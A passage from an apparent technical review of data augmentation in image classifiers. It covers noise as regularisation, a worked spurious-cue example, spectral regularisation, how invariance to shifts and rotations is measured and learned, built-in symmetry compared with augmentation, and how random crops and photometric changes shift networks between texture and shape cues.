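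(f(x) − y)² + σ² Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + σ² (f(x) − y) Σᵢ ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

The middle term penalises sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when an input value changes slightly. The last term is awkward because it can be negative and involves second derivatives, but Bishop's main result is that it becomes negligible at the minimum. The function with the lowest loss outputs the average label for each input, plus a correction of order σ². Its errors f(x) − y therefore nearly cancel on average, even if individual errors are large, and the last term shrinks to order σ⁴.

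The argument holds only when the noise is small, the dataset is large and the network is flexible enough to come close to the best function. It describes the minimum, so it is less informative about a network early in training. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), which concerns decoding speech from brain signals, derives a similar penalty for noise added along chosen directions. The second-derivative term in that derivation vanishes if the decoder is nearly linear along those directions or its errors are close to zero, so the approximation improves as training converges.

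Bishop also treated the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use. Take a network that turns a score a into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) for one of two classes. In terms of the score, his penalty is

½σ² p(1 − p) Σᵢ (∂a/∂xᵢ)²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network gives two classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%. The same sensitivity therefore adds about 25 times as much to the loss in the first case as in the second.

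Other kinds of noise weight the sensitivity penalty differently. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) analyses impulse noise, which overwrites randomly chosen pixels, and finds that the penalty also depends on pixel contrast.

### A worked example with two cues

A model with two inputs is enough to show how such a penalty affects a spurious correlation. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core cue x₁ has size 1 and the spurious cue x₂ has size 2. In training, both always have the same sign as the label, so every training input is (y, 2y). The model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts its sign.

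With noise of variance 1 on both cues, training minimises

(w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)² + w₁² + w₂²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives w₁ = 1 − s and w₂ = 2(1 − s), where s = w₁ + 2w₂. Substituting both into s gives s = 5(1 − s), so s = 5/6, w₁ = 1/6 and w₂ = 1/3. A test input with label +1 and a reversed spurious cue, (1, −2), scores 1/6 − 2/3 = −1/2, so the model misclassifies it.

If only the spurious cue is noisy, the penalty is w₂². The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 bring both the loss and the penalty to zero, and the reversed input gets the correct score of 1.

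| Noise variance | Core weight | Spurious weight | Score of (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, training from zero weights | 1/5 | 2/5 | −3/5 |
| 1 on both cues | 1/6 | 1/3 | −1/2 |
| 100 on both cues | 1/105 | 2/105 | −1/35 |
| 1 on the core cue only | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |
| 1 on the spurious cue only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 on the spurious cue only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The effect of noise depends more on which cue it disturbs than on how strong it is. Adding equal noise to both cues shrinks both weights but keeps their ratio at one to two, so the model still misclassifies the reversed input however much noise is added. A hundredth as much noise corrects the error if it is added only to the spurious cue. If the noise has variance a on the core cue and b on the spurious cue, the weights are in the ratio 1/a to 2/b, and the model classifies the reversed input correctly only if b is more than four times a.

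The strength of the augmentation still affects how long training takes. With variance 0.01 on the spurious cue, gradient descent from zero quickly comes close to the weights 1/5 and 2/5, then drifts towards 1 and 0 roughly 2,500 times more slowly. Stopping training early would therefore keep the shortcut.

The example also assumes that the core cue always matches the label. If it matches in only 90% of training inputs, while the spurious cue matches in all of them, the spurious cue carries information that the core cue lacks. Noise added to the spurious cue alone must then have a variance above 1.8 for the model to classify (1, −2) correctly. With equal noise on both cues, the model still misclassifies this input at every noise strength.

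### Spectral regularisation, and when augmentation harms

Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, generalise the noise penalty. They study linear models with squared loss and augmentations whose altered copies average to the original. For any such augmentation, the average loss on the altered copies equals the loss on the originals plus

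wᵀCw

where the matrix C records how much the augmentation varies each input value and which values vary together. Gaussian noise has C = σ²I, which treats every direction alike.

The solution is the same as that of ridge regression on data rescaled by dividing each direction by the amount of variation the augmentation adds to it. Lin and colleagues call this *spectral regularisation*, because it changes the spectrum of the data, which is the list of variances along its main directions. The model makes most use of directions that still have a large variance after the rescaling. Noise that is equal in all directions does not change their order, as with the two cues.

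Random masking sets each input value to zero with probability β and scales up the rest to preserve the average. Its penalty on each squared weight is β/(1 − β) times the mean square of the corresponding input, so the penalty is heavier for larger inputs. In the two-cue example, it is four times as heavy for the spurious cue as for the core cue, and the reversed input scores zero. Masking removes the spurious cue's size advantage without giving the core cue one. Lin and colleagues prove that, in their model, Cutout with a small blanked block has about the same effect on error as masking the same share of values independently.

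They also explain why very weak augmentation can differ from none. When a model has more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. As the augmentation's strength approaches zero, its penalty becomes negligible next to the loss but still determines which of these settings is selected. The last row of the table above shows a small example.

Whether augmentation lowers the error depends on two quantities. One is the variance between models fitted to different training sets, which any random augmentation reduces in this theory. The other is the systematic error that remains after averaging over those models. Statisticians call it bias too, a further use of that word. Stronger augmentation can raise it, and Lin and colleagues identify several cases in which it does harm:

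- If there are more inputs than examples and the model predicts a number, masking can erase useful structure. Useful information often lies in the few directions in which data vary most, and masking evens the directions out.
- If the altered copies don't average to the original, training and test data differ. This does less harm in classification, where only the sign of the score counts. Doubling every training input halves the weights but leaves the predicted classes unchanged.
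- If the augmentation disturbs the informative inputs more than the others, the bound on the systematic error rises to that of a model that always answers zero. An upper bound doesn't prove that the error gets so large, but a simulation went the same way. Lin and colleagues used 128 inputs, one of them informative, and masked the others with probability 0.2. Masking the informative input more often raised the systematic error and left the variance about the same.

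According to Lin and colleagues, the group-averaging guarantee that symmetric augmentation reduces error applies mainly when there are more examples than weights. Otherwise, models trained with the same augmentation can generalise poorly. However, they suspect that the evening out of directions is specific to linear models with many inputs, so its relevance to deep networks is uncertain.

Test error also depends on whether the program stores altered copies or draws new ones at every step. Without augmentation, a linear model's test error peaks sharply when the number of training examples equals the number of inputs, which was 128 in one experiment. With k stored copies of each example, the peak moved to about 128/k examples and almost disappeared once k exceeded 8. With new copies at every step, there was no peak.

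*Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) extends the analysis to models that compute fixed random features of the input and train only the weights on those features. In its simulations, too, augmentation helps mainly by lowering variance. But its formulas describe whole distributions of data, and practitioners can't yet use them to predict whether a particular augmentation will help on a given dataset.

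### Augmentation as feature manipulation

The linear theory describes where training ends. A deep network often stops changing much once it classifies all its training images correctly, so the order in which it learns cues also matters. In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) argue that augmentation works largely by changing this order.

In one example, most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and face right. The network may learn to recognise cows by the grass and the direction they face, then memorise the few photographs that it cannot classify from either cue. Blurring weakens the fine texture of the grass, which makes that cue harder to learn. Flipping the photographs horizontally makes left-facing cows as common as right-facing ones.

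Their mathematical model represents an image as a set of patches. One patch contains one of K useful features, with a sign that gives the label, and feature k occurs in a fraction ρ_k of the images. Another patch contains strong random noise, different in every image, which is worthless for new images but enough to identify a training image. The network is a small convolutional one with two layers. Its response to a weak match grows as a power q of the match, with q at least 3, so learning starts slowly and accelerates. If g is the match between a detector and feature k, then early in training

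dg/dt ≈ ρ_k g^(q−1)

up to constants. From a small random starting value g₀, the detector needs a time of about 1/(ρ_k g₀^(q−2)) to learn the feature. Memorising an image through noise of strength s takes about n/(s^q g₀^(q−2)), because a single image supplies only 1/n of the gradient. Comparing the two times shows that the network learns the feature first if

ρ_k ≫ s^q/n

If ρ_k is much smaller than s^q/n, the network memorises the images that contain the feature. Their loss is then low, so they hardly change the weights any more.

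Shen and colleagues prove what a network learns with and without augmentation from a dataset with one common feature and several rare ones. Without augmentation, the network classifies every training image correctly but learns none of the rare features. Its error on new images is at least about half the share of images that contain a rare feature, or nearly 25% in their example. Their augmentation replaces each useful feature with each of the others in turn, so that all occur equally often. The network then learns every feature, and its error approaches zero.

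No standard augmentation swaps useful features so exactly. The theorems also assume far more dimensions per patch than there are training images. With 150,528 dimensions, the number of values in a 224-by-224 colour image, their example setting would have only about 51 training images and two useful features. Finally, the theorems compare networks when they first classify all training images correctly by a clear margin, so it remains open whether the networks would learn the rare features with longer training.

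Two of the paper's experiments test the idea outside these assumptions. In one, a small convolutional network had to find a coloured pixel among 15 positions. Unless the noise was very strong, adding examples with the pixel always in the same place generally did not improve accuracy on a balanced test set, and sometimes lowered it. Adding more common examples can therefore make rare cases harder to learn.

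The other experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Shen and colleagues kept at least half of the photographs and replaced the rest with altered copies of those they kept, at most one per photograph. The copies stayed fixed throughout training. The network was nearly as accurate as one trained on 50,000 different photographs. They consider one copy too few to teach the network an invariance, so the result counts against invariance as the whole explanation. But it doesn't show that feature manipulation is responsible, because Chen and colleagues show that averaging over even a few transformations lowers variance, which could also explain the result.

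Shen and colleagues only sketch the argument for spurious cues. The theorems cover noise that differs from image to image, whereas a cue such as grass appears in many images. In the sketch, the network's match with a spurious feature grows at a rate proportional to the difference between the feature's frequencies in the two classes, so the network quickly learns a cue that is common in one class and rare in the other. An experiment with artificial pixels added to photographs of cats and dogs supports this.

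*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network trained without augmentation. The network can use a simple spurious feature or a core feature that depends on a combination of inputs. The paper proves that the core feature emerges more slowly when the spurious feature is easier to learn. In its experiments, the network kept the spurious feature even after learning the core one, and in some settings the two were in separate parts of the network. An augmentation that only makes the core feature easier to learn may therefore not remove the spurious one.

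## Do augmented networks become invariant to the transformations?

Training on altered copies of images usually makes a network more invariant to the alterations, but rarely fully invariant. The gain depends on the transformation, the range used in training, and how closely a new image resembles the training images. Invariance can also do harm, because some transformations change the correct label or remove a useful cue.

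### How to measure invariance

The simplest test is to transform an image and check whether the predicted class changes. *Consistency* is the share of cases in which the predicted class stays the same after a random transformation. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) also uses a stricter measure, adversarial robustness, which counts an image only if no transformation in a given range changes the prediction. An image whose predicted class changes under one of eight possible shifts scores 7/8 on consistency and 0 on adversarial robustness.

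The predicted class is a coarse measure, since a fall in the probability of "gull" from 90% to 51% leaves it unchanged. Some researchers therefore compare all the class probabilities before the transformation, p, with those after it, p′, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/p′ⱼ)

This is zero if nothing changes. With two classes, a move from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40% gives about 0.23.

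Other measures look inside the network, usually at the embedding, the list of numbers that the last layer before the classifier produces. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compute the distance d between the embeddings of an image and its transformed copy, and the distance b between the embeddings of an image and a transformed copy of an unrelated image. Their score is

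invariance = (b − d)/b

If d is 0.1 and b is 0.8, the score is 0.875. The baseline matters because a very strong blur makes all images look alike, which would bring all their embeddings closer together. If we looked only at d, the network would then seem to have an invariance that it doesn't have.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) measures how fast the output changes at the start of a transformation, for instance per pixel of shift. This also captures the effect of shifts smaller than a pixel, which tests that shift by whole pixels miss.

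All these measures ignore accuracy. A network that answers "gull" to everything is perfectly invariant.

### Why a shift of one pixel can change the answer

Convolutional networks can change their predictions when an image moves by one pixel, although many researchers assumed for years that the networks' design and training on random crops made them nearly invariant to small shifts. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One test cut out a random square, as in training, and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. This changed the predicted class in 6% to 7% of cases for three networks from PyTorch. Another test shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The predictions of the same three networks changed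 in 18% to 20% of cases, and the worst result for any network was close to 30%.

The architecture is not fully invariant to shifts because it subsamples. A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts, so if the network added up a detector's responses over the whole image, the sum would stay the same wherever the object was. But most networks discard some positions to save computation, for example by keeping only every second response. If a detector responds only when a beak is exactly in the centre of its field, that response may be kept when the beak is at an even position and discarded when it is at an odd one. InceptionResNetV2, one of the tested networks, reduces the resolution by a factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance is guaranteed for only one shift in 3,600.

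Signal processing has a standard remedy, which is to blur before subsampling. Azulay and Weiss show with a row of seven numbers why this is not enough for a neural network:

| Step | Feature in position 3 | Feature in position 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blur | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 |
| Keep every second value | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 4, 0 |
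| Keep only values above 5 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

After subsampling, each row still adds up to 8. The threshold, which stands for the nonlinear step in a network layer, then changes the sums to 6 and 0. In tests, the answer from networks with added blur still changed in about 15% of cases when the photograph was much smaller than in training.

Augmentation could make up for this, since random crops show the network many shifted versions of each photograph, but the training loss rewards invariance only on the training images, which are very similar in composition. Almost all ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the face. Azulay and Weiss measured how similar each test photograph was to its ten nearest training photographs. A one-pixel shift hardly ever changed the prediction for the most similar photographs, but it changed the prediction in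 nearly 30% of cases for the least similar, even with the kind of crop used in training.

Later networks are more stable. Shifman and Weiss moved the crop window by one pixel, which removed one column or row of pixels from the picture and added a new one, as when a camera turns slightly. They tested whether the shift changed the predicted class, and whether it changed which of 1,300 photographs of the same class had the most similar embedding.

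| Network | Class changes under a random shift | Class changes under at least one shift | Most similar photograph changes under at least one shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, DINOv2 is a transformer trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, and AFC is a convolutional network designed to be invariant to shifts. Scale has clearly made the predicted class more invariant, but it has helped less with the embeddings. This matters because many other programs take embeddings from networks like DINOv2 as input.

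Shifman and Weiss also found a way to stabilise an existing network that takes little computation. At test time, their program scores every possible crop with a fixed formula and gives the network only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest. With DINOv2, some one-pixel shift could change the predicted class of 6.6% of images. The method lowered that share to about 1.3%, but it also reduced accuracy by about 1.5 points.

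### How much comes from augmentation and how much from the photographs

Bouchacourt and colleagues separated the parts of the random resized crop by training ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on ImageNet with different augmentations:

| Augmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (central crop of fixed size) | 63.49% |
| Central crop of random size | 67.84% |
| Crop of fixed size at a random position | 67.93% |
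| Shift by up to 30% | 69.14% |
| Shift by up to 30%, then central crop of random size | 69.30% |
| Random resized crop | 70.05% |

Shifts alone produce most of the gain from augmentation, even though convolutional networks are supposed to handle shifts already. Subsampling may explain this, because it can make a network's output change when the image shifts, so the network can still learn from shifted copies.

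They then measured invariance in ResNet-18 and a vision transformer before training, after training without augmentation, and after training with random resized crops and flips. Most of the invariance to shifts and colour changes came from training on unaugmented photographs. Augmentation added a little invariance to shifts and almost none to changes of scale. Training lowered invariance to rotation and shear, which is of little use for photographs of upright objects. The transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than ResNet-18.

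A network can score high on this scale and still show the changed predictions that Azulay and Weiss found, because an embedding can cross the boundary between two dog breeds while moving very little compared with the distance between unrelated photographs.

The experiment covers only crops and flips, and other augmentations can have larger effects. *SEIS* (2026), a method for scoring invariance and equivariance separately, tested training on copies altered by affine transformations, which include shifts, rotations, scalings and shears. Networks trained on small photographs had an equivariance score of about 0.62 with this augmentation and 0.45 without it, so the augmented networks kept more information about how an image had moved. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) found that random crops and RandAugment made the middle and later layers more equivariant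 to shifts, whereas the other augmentations it tested had no significant effect. In that study, however, all the equivariance the networks learned was plain invariance.

Gruver and colleagues compared 410 trained networks. The more accurate ones were generally more equivariant to shifts, rotations and shears, and convolutional networks were not significantly more equivariant than transformers of the same accuracy. Larger networks, more data and newer training recipes reduced equivariance error more than adding blur before subsampling did. Much of the benefit of one of these recipes comes from Mixup and CutMix, which have no obvious connection to shifts. Since the recipes differ in many ways at once, the comparison can't isolate the effect of augmentation.

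### Beyond the range of the training data

A network trained on rotations of up to 30 degrees won't necessarily handle a rotation of 90 degrees. Azulay and Weiss tested this kind of extrapolation on CIFAR-10. They trained one network without augmentation, one on photographs shrunk and moved around on a black background, and one on photographs enlarged and cropped. Each augmentation made the network less sensitive to one-pixel shifts mainly at the image sizes it had covered. A network without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts even at sizes it had never seen, but leaving out subsampling takes too much computation for large images.

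*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) notes that in practice people usually augment over only part of a group of transformations and hope that the network generalises to the rest. In its experiments, an ordinary network trained with augmentation over the whole group performed the task as well across orientations as a network with built-in symmetry, but the ordinary network's outputs never became exactly equivariant.

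Invariance also weakens on unfamiliar kinds of images. Gruver and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet were less equivariant on its test photographs than on its training ones, and even less so on microscope images of tissue and photographs of the retina. Convolutional networks and transformers showed similar declines.

A network could also generalise from one class to another. If it learns from thousands of rotated examples of one character that orientation doesn't matter, it could apply this to a character with only five examples. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, found that networks mostly fail to do this. They used handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, the largest with 4,828 training examples and the smallest with 5. In separate datasets, they rotated each character, changed the brightness of its background,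 or made its strokes thicker or thinner. They altered each image only once, so that a small class contained few variations.

Zhou and colleagues transformed test images and found that, for all three transformations, the predicted probabilities changed more for smaller classes. The same trend appeared when every class had the same number of original characters and the larger classes differed only in having more transformed copies of them, so the variety of transformations explains most of the effect. Showing the small classes more often during training helped only partly, because it repeats the same few variations.

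Augmentation avoids this problem if the programmer knows the transformation, since the program can apply it to every class. When Zhou and colleagues used the true transformation as augmentation, the average accuracy over classes rose from 39.5% to 53.6% for changes in stroke thickness, but only from 42.2% to 44.2% for changes in background brightness.

When the transformations were unknown, a generative network trained on the whole dataset produced realistic variations of images in the classes with few examples. Training with these variations raised accuracy on German traffic signs from 64.5% to 75.2%. It did not improve accuracy on a collection of 8,142 species, and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ordinary RandAugment did better in two of three comparisons.

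### Objects look larger in training than in testing

The random resized crop also makes training and test images systematically different. Suppose a square photograph has sides of S pixels, and a square crop keeps a share a of its area. The crop's sides are √a·S pixels long, so enlarging it to 224 pixels multiplies the size of every object by 224/(√a·S). At test time, the usual program resizes the photograph to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224, which multiplies sizes by 256/S. The ratio of the two is

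size in testing / size in training = √a · 256/224

When a is spread evenly between 0.08 and 1, √a averages about 0.71 and the ratio about 0.8. For the smallest crops, the ratio is about a third. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues derived this result in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) and tested its effect on accuracy.

If networks were invariant to scale, the mismatch would do no harm. Touvron and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on crops of 224 pixels and tested it on larger and smaller versions of the same images:

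| Test size in pixels | 128 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 76.6% |

The best size in the table, 288 pixels, makes objects 1.29 times as large as they are at the usual 224, close to the factor of 1.25 that would cancel the average mismatch. Larger images also carry more detail, so object size may not explain the whole gain. They also change the statistics of the last averaging layer, because it averages over more positions. Touvron and colleagues corrected for this by briefly retraining only the last layers at the test size. With 320-pixel test images, accuracy rose to 79.8%.

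Bouchacourt and colleagues studied the same problem by changing how often each crop area occurred during training, while keeping the range at 8% to 100%. Moderately favouring large crops gave 70.17% accuracy, about the same as the standard crop. Strongly favouring small crops lowered accuracy to 63.74%, hardly better than no augmentation. A network needs some variation in size during training, but the sizes also have to resemble those in the test.

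### Augmentation compared with built-in symmetry

A designer can also build a symmetry into the network. For rotations by 90 degrees, the designer can use every feature detector in all four orientations with the same weights, or run the network on all four rotated copies of an image and average the outputs. The symmetry then holds from the start of training and for every input, including images unlike any in the training set.

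Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that augmentation can make an ensemble equivariant. An ensemble here is a set of networks that differ only in their random starting weights and whose outputs are averaged. The theorem assumes an infinite number of infinitely wide networks, squared loss, and a training set that contains every image in every orientation. The average output is then exactly equivariant throughout training and for any input, although the individual networks are not. Roughly, neither the random starting weights nor the training images favour any orientation, so the average doesn't either. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extended the result to networks of finite width trained with random augmentation, under a symmetry condition on the architecture.

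Gerken and Kessel trained networks on small pictures of clothing in 16 orientations, then tested them on handwritten digits, which were new to the networks. A single augmented network gave the same answer for 12.8 of the 16 orientations on average, compared with 15.2 for an ensemble of 100 and 15.1 for a network with built-in symmetry. The built-in symmetry was imperfect because rotating a picture by 22.5 degrees requires interpolation. Agreement doesn't imply correctness here, since a network trained only on clothing can't identify digits. Training 100 networks to achieve invariance also takes a lot of computation.

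Much of the advantage of built-in symmetry may come from averaging outputs over rotated copies of the input at test time. In *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a network with built-in symmetry solved a task with 12 rotations from 400 examples. The same kind of network trained with augmentation instead never reached the target accuracy for three or more rotations. When it also averaged its outputs at test time, it matched the network with built-in symmetry.

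On ordinary image tasks, augmentation often works as well as building invariance into the network, or better. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022), augmented networks beat exactly invariant ones when training sets were small or medium-sized. The paper attributes this to augmentation regularising the network as well as encouraging invariance. Gruver and colleagues took a transformer pretrained on photographs and trained it further on handwritten digits rotated by any angle. Its error was 1.14%, lower than that of four networks designed for rotations, though the best such network reached 0.68%.

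Building symmetry into a network can greatly increase the computation it needs or reduce it. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) redesigned a transformer so that shifts hardly affect it. They tested it with cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. After a random half-pixel shift, the redesigned network kept the same prediction for 99.4% of images, compared with 89.8% for the original. Its accuracy was almost the same (81.8%, compared with 82.0%), but training took 487 hours instead of 69 on the same machine. For flips, *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) presents a design with about half the weights and half the arithmetic of an ordinary network.

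The largest comparisons come mostly from physics and chemistry, where many symmetries are exact, and they disagree:

- *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) found that augmentation made an ordinary transformer as data-efficient as an equivariant one when training ran for thousands of epochs. With a single epoch, augmentation made no difference.
- *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) studied networks that predict the forces between atoms. How quickly they improved with scale depended on the architecture, and adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not bring the benefits of building it in.
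- *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) found that the error in predicting properties of molecules fell faster with more data if the symmetry was built in. With little data, the augmented network was sometimes better, contrary to the common view that built-in symmetry helps most when data are scarce.

These results favour built-in symmetry where the symmetry is exact and the answer must hold for unfamiliar inputs. Photographs rarely meet the first condition.

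### When invariance is wrong

Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees can turn it into a 9. If augmentation rotates digits by any angle and keeps their labels, a shape that could be either digit appears with each label about equally often, and a network minimizes its average loss by giving each label a probability of 50%. About a fifth of the handwritten digits in MNIST are 6s and 9s, so if only orientation distinguished them, the error on rotated digits would be around 10%. The best network reached 0.68%, so handwritten 6s and 9s must nearly always differ in some other detail, unlike those in a typeface whose 9 is exactly an inverted 6.

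Flipping a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side of the body. The label "pneumonia" stays correct, but "pneumonia in the left lung" becomes wrong. A program can correct that label by swapping "left" and "right" whenever it flips the image, which trains the network to be equivariant instead of invariant. The swap can't correct the label "normal", because the mirrored image resembles dextrocardia, a rare condition in which the heart points to the right.

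Other transformations preserve the label but remove a helpful cue, such as the upright orientation of most photographs. *Quick ViTs* (2025) found that a transformer did well on ImageNet with rotation and flip symmetry built into only the first half of its layers, so the later layers could still use orientation. Azulay and Weiss similarly warn that enforcing invariance for every possible input may lower accuracy on photographs, because their typical composition is informative.

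Even the horizontal flip, which most recipes treat as harmless, changes photographs in detectable ways. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 to tell original photographs of people on Instagram from their mirror images. The network reached 92% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from traces of image processing near the edges and corners, and it fell to 80% with random crops. After they also removed photographs containing text, it was still 74%. The remaining cues included shirt collars, which button on a particular side, and guitars, which most players hold the same way round. On a different collection of photographs, the networks reached only 55% to 59%.

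Some of the asymmetry comes from the camera. Most cameras record one colour per pixel, reconstruct the other two from neighbouring pixels, and then compress the picture as a JPEG file. Reconstruction and compression each treat left and right slightly differently. Random cropping hides the trace of either step alone, but when an image has gone through both, a network can still detect a flip after cropping, even if the image is only random noise.

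Whether an invariance helps depends on the task. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) tested this with artificial images, training networks on one task and reusing them for another. Accuracy on the new task depended far more on whether the network had learned the invariances that task required than on the number of training images, the architecture or the similarity of the classes.

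## How do crops, colour changes, noise and blur shift reliance on texture, shape and fine detail?

An invariance test shows which changes a network ignores, but not which cues it uses. Research on these cues has mostly covered two, an object's shape and its surface texture. In the standard test, networks trained with random cropping rely more on texture, while those trained with colour changes, noise or blur rely more on shape. Training with noise also makes a network rely less on fine detail, which helps it with grainy pictures but hurts it with foggy ones. Since 2025, some researchers have disputed whether ordinary networks depend on texture as much as the standard test suggests.

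### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to make images whose shape and texture point to different classes. Style transfer keeps the outlines of one picture and gives it the surface patterns of another. One of these images was the cat with an elephant's skin. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its three most probable classes included no kind of cat.

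For the test, the researchers took 160 photographs of objects from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures from the same categories. They kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly, and combined them into 1,280 images. The networks chose among 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the program converted each answer into one of the 16 categories, for example "tabby cat" into "cat". People saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons.

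*Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape matches / (shape matches + texture matches)

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested a ResNet-50 that chose the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7/(11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. This score excludes the other 39.9% of the images, for which the network chose a category that matched neither cue.

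In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues had also tried simpler pictures without texture, such as black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks recognised these much less often than people did, but that could be because such pictures look unlike the training photographs. The conflict images were meant to avoid this problem by staying closer to natural images.

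### Training on photographs in the style of paintings

To test whether the bias comes from the architecture, Geirhos and colleagues made a version of ImageNet in which texture does not help predict the class. They gave every training photograph the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. The label stayed the same, so this is a form of augmentation, although they made only one stylised copy of each photograph. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used for the test images, so that a network couldn't do well on the test just by learning one method's quirks.

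A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary photographs, so the same architecture can learn to rely on either shape or texture, depending on the data. An experiment with BagNets, which can only use small patches of an image and not their arrangement, confirmed that stylising removes most of the useful local texture. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its five most probable answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When trained and tested on stylised images, it did so for only 10.0%.

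Training on stylised images alone cost a lot of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Mixing the two kinds recovered most of it, and a final round of training on photographs brought accuracy slightly above the starting point:

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylised images | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs only | 76.7% | 75.1 |

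The detection score comes from a different dataset, on which a detector built around each network drew boxes around objects. An object's outline matters more for drawing a box around it than for naming it.

Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the label. One set consisted of Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form the outline of a larger letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to do so. These architectures can therefore learn shape, so their low shape scores must come largely from training on ImageNet.

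### Why random crops favour texture

Part of that training is the random resized crop, which by default keeps as little as 8% of the picture. Hermann and colleagues trained four networks with this crop and again with a central crop, then measured their shape bias:

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, central crops | Accuracy, random crops | Accuracy, central crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
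| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

All four networks relied more on shape when trained with central crops, but their ImageNet accuracy was 3 to 9 points lower. Inception-ResNet v2 showed this gap in shape bias throughout training, so its gap doesn't depend on when training stopped.

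This is probably because small crops make shape unreliable. If a cat fills most of a photograph, a crop with a tenth of the area may contain only fur from part of its flank, without the outline, but the label is still "cat". The next epoch's crop shows a different part of the outline, while the fur looks much the same apart from its scale. The network can therefore lower its loss on all these crops by relying on fur. In the two-cue model of noise, disturbing one cue likewise moves weight to the other.

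Hermann and colleagues also raised the minimum crop area in steps from 8% to 64% of the image, and found that shape bias increased while ImageNet accuracy fell. This supports the explanation that small crops reduce shape bias by removing much of an object's outline. However, larger crops also differ less from one another, so they regularise the network less.

### Colour changes, blur and noise favour shape

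To test photometric transformations, Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with one added at a time, applying it to half the images in each batch. They did this with random crops, and again with central crops and no flips.

| Added augmentation | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, central crops | Accuracy, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 25.2% | 76.6% |
| Rotation by 90°, 180° or 270° | 19.4% | 19.1% | 75.7% |
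| Cutout | 21.4% | 20.3% | 76.9% |
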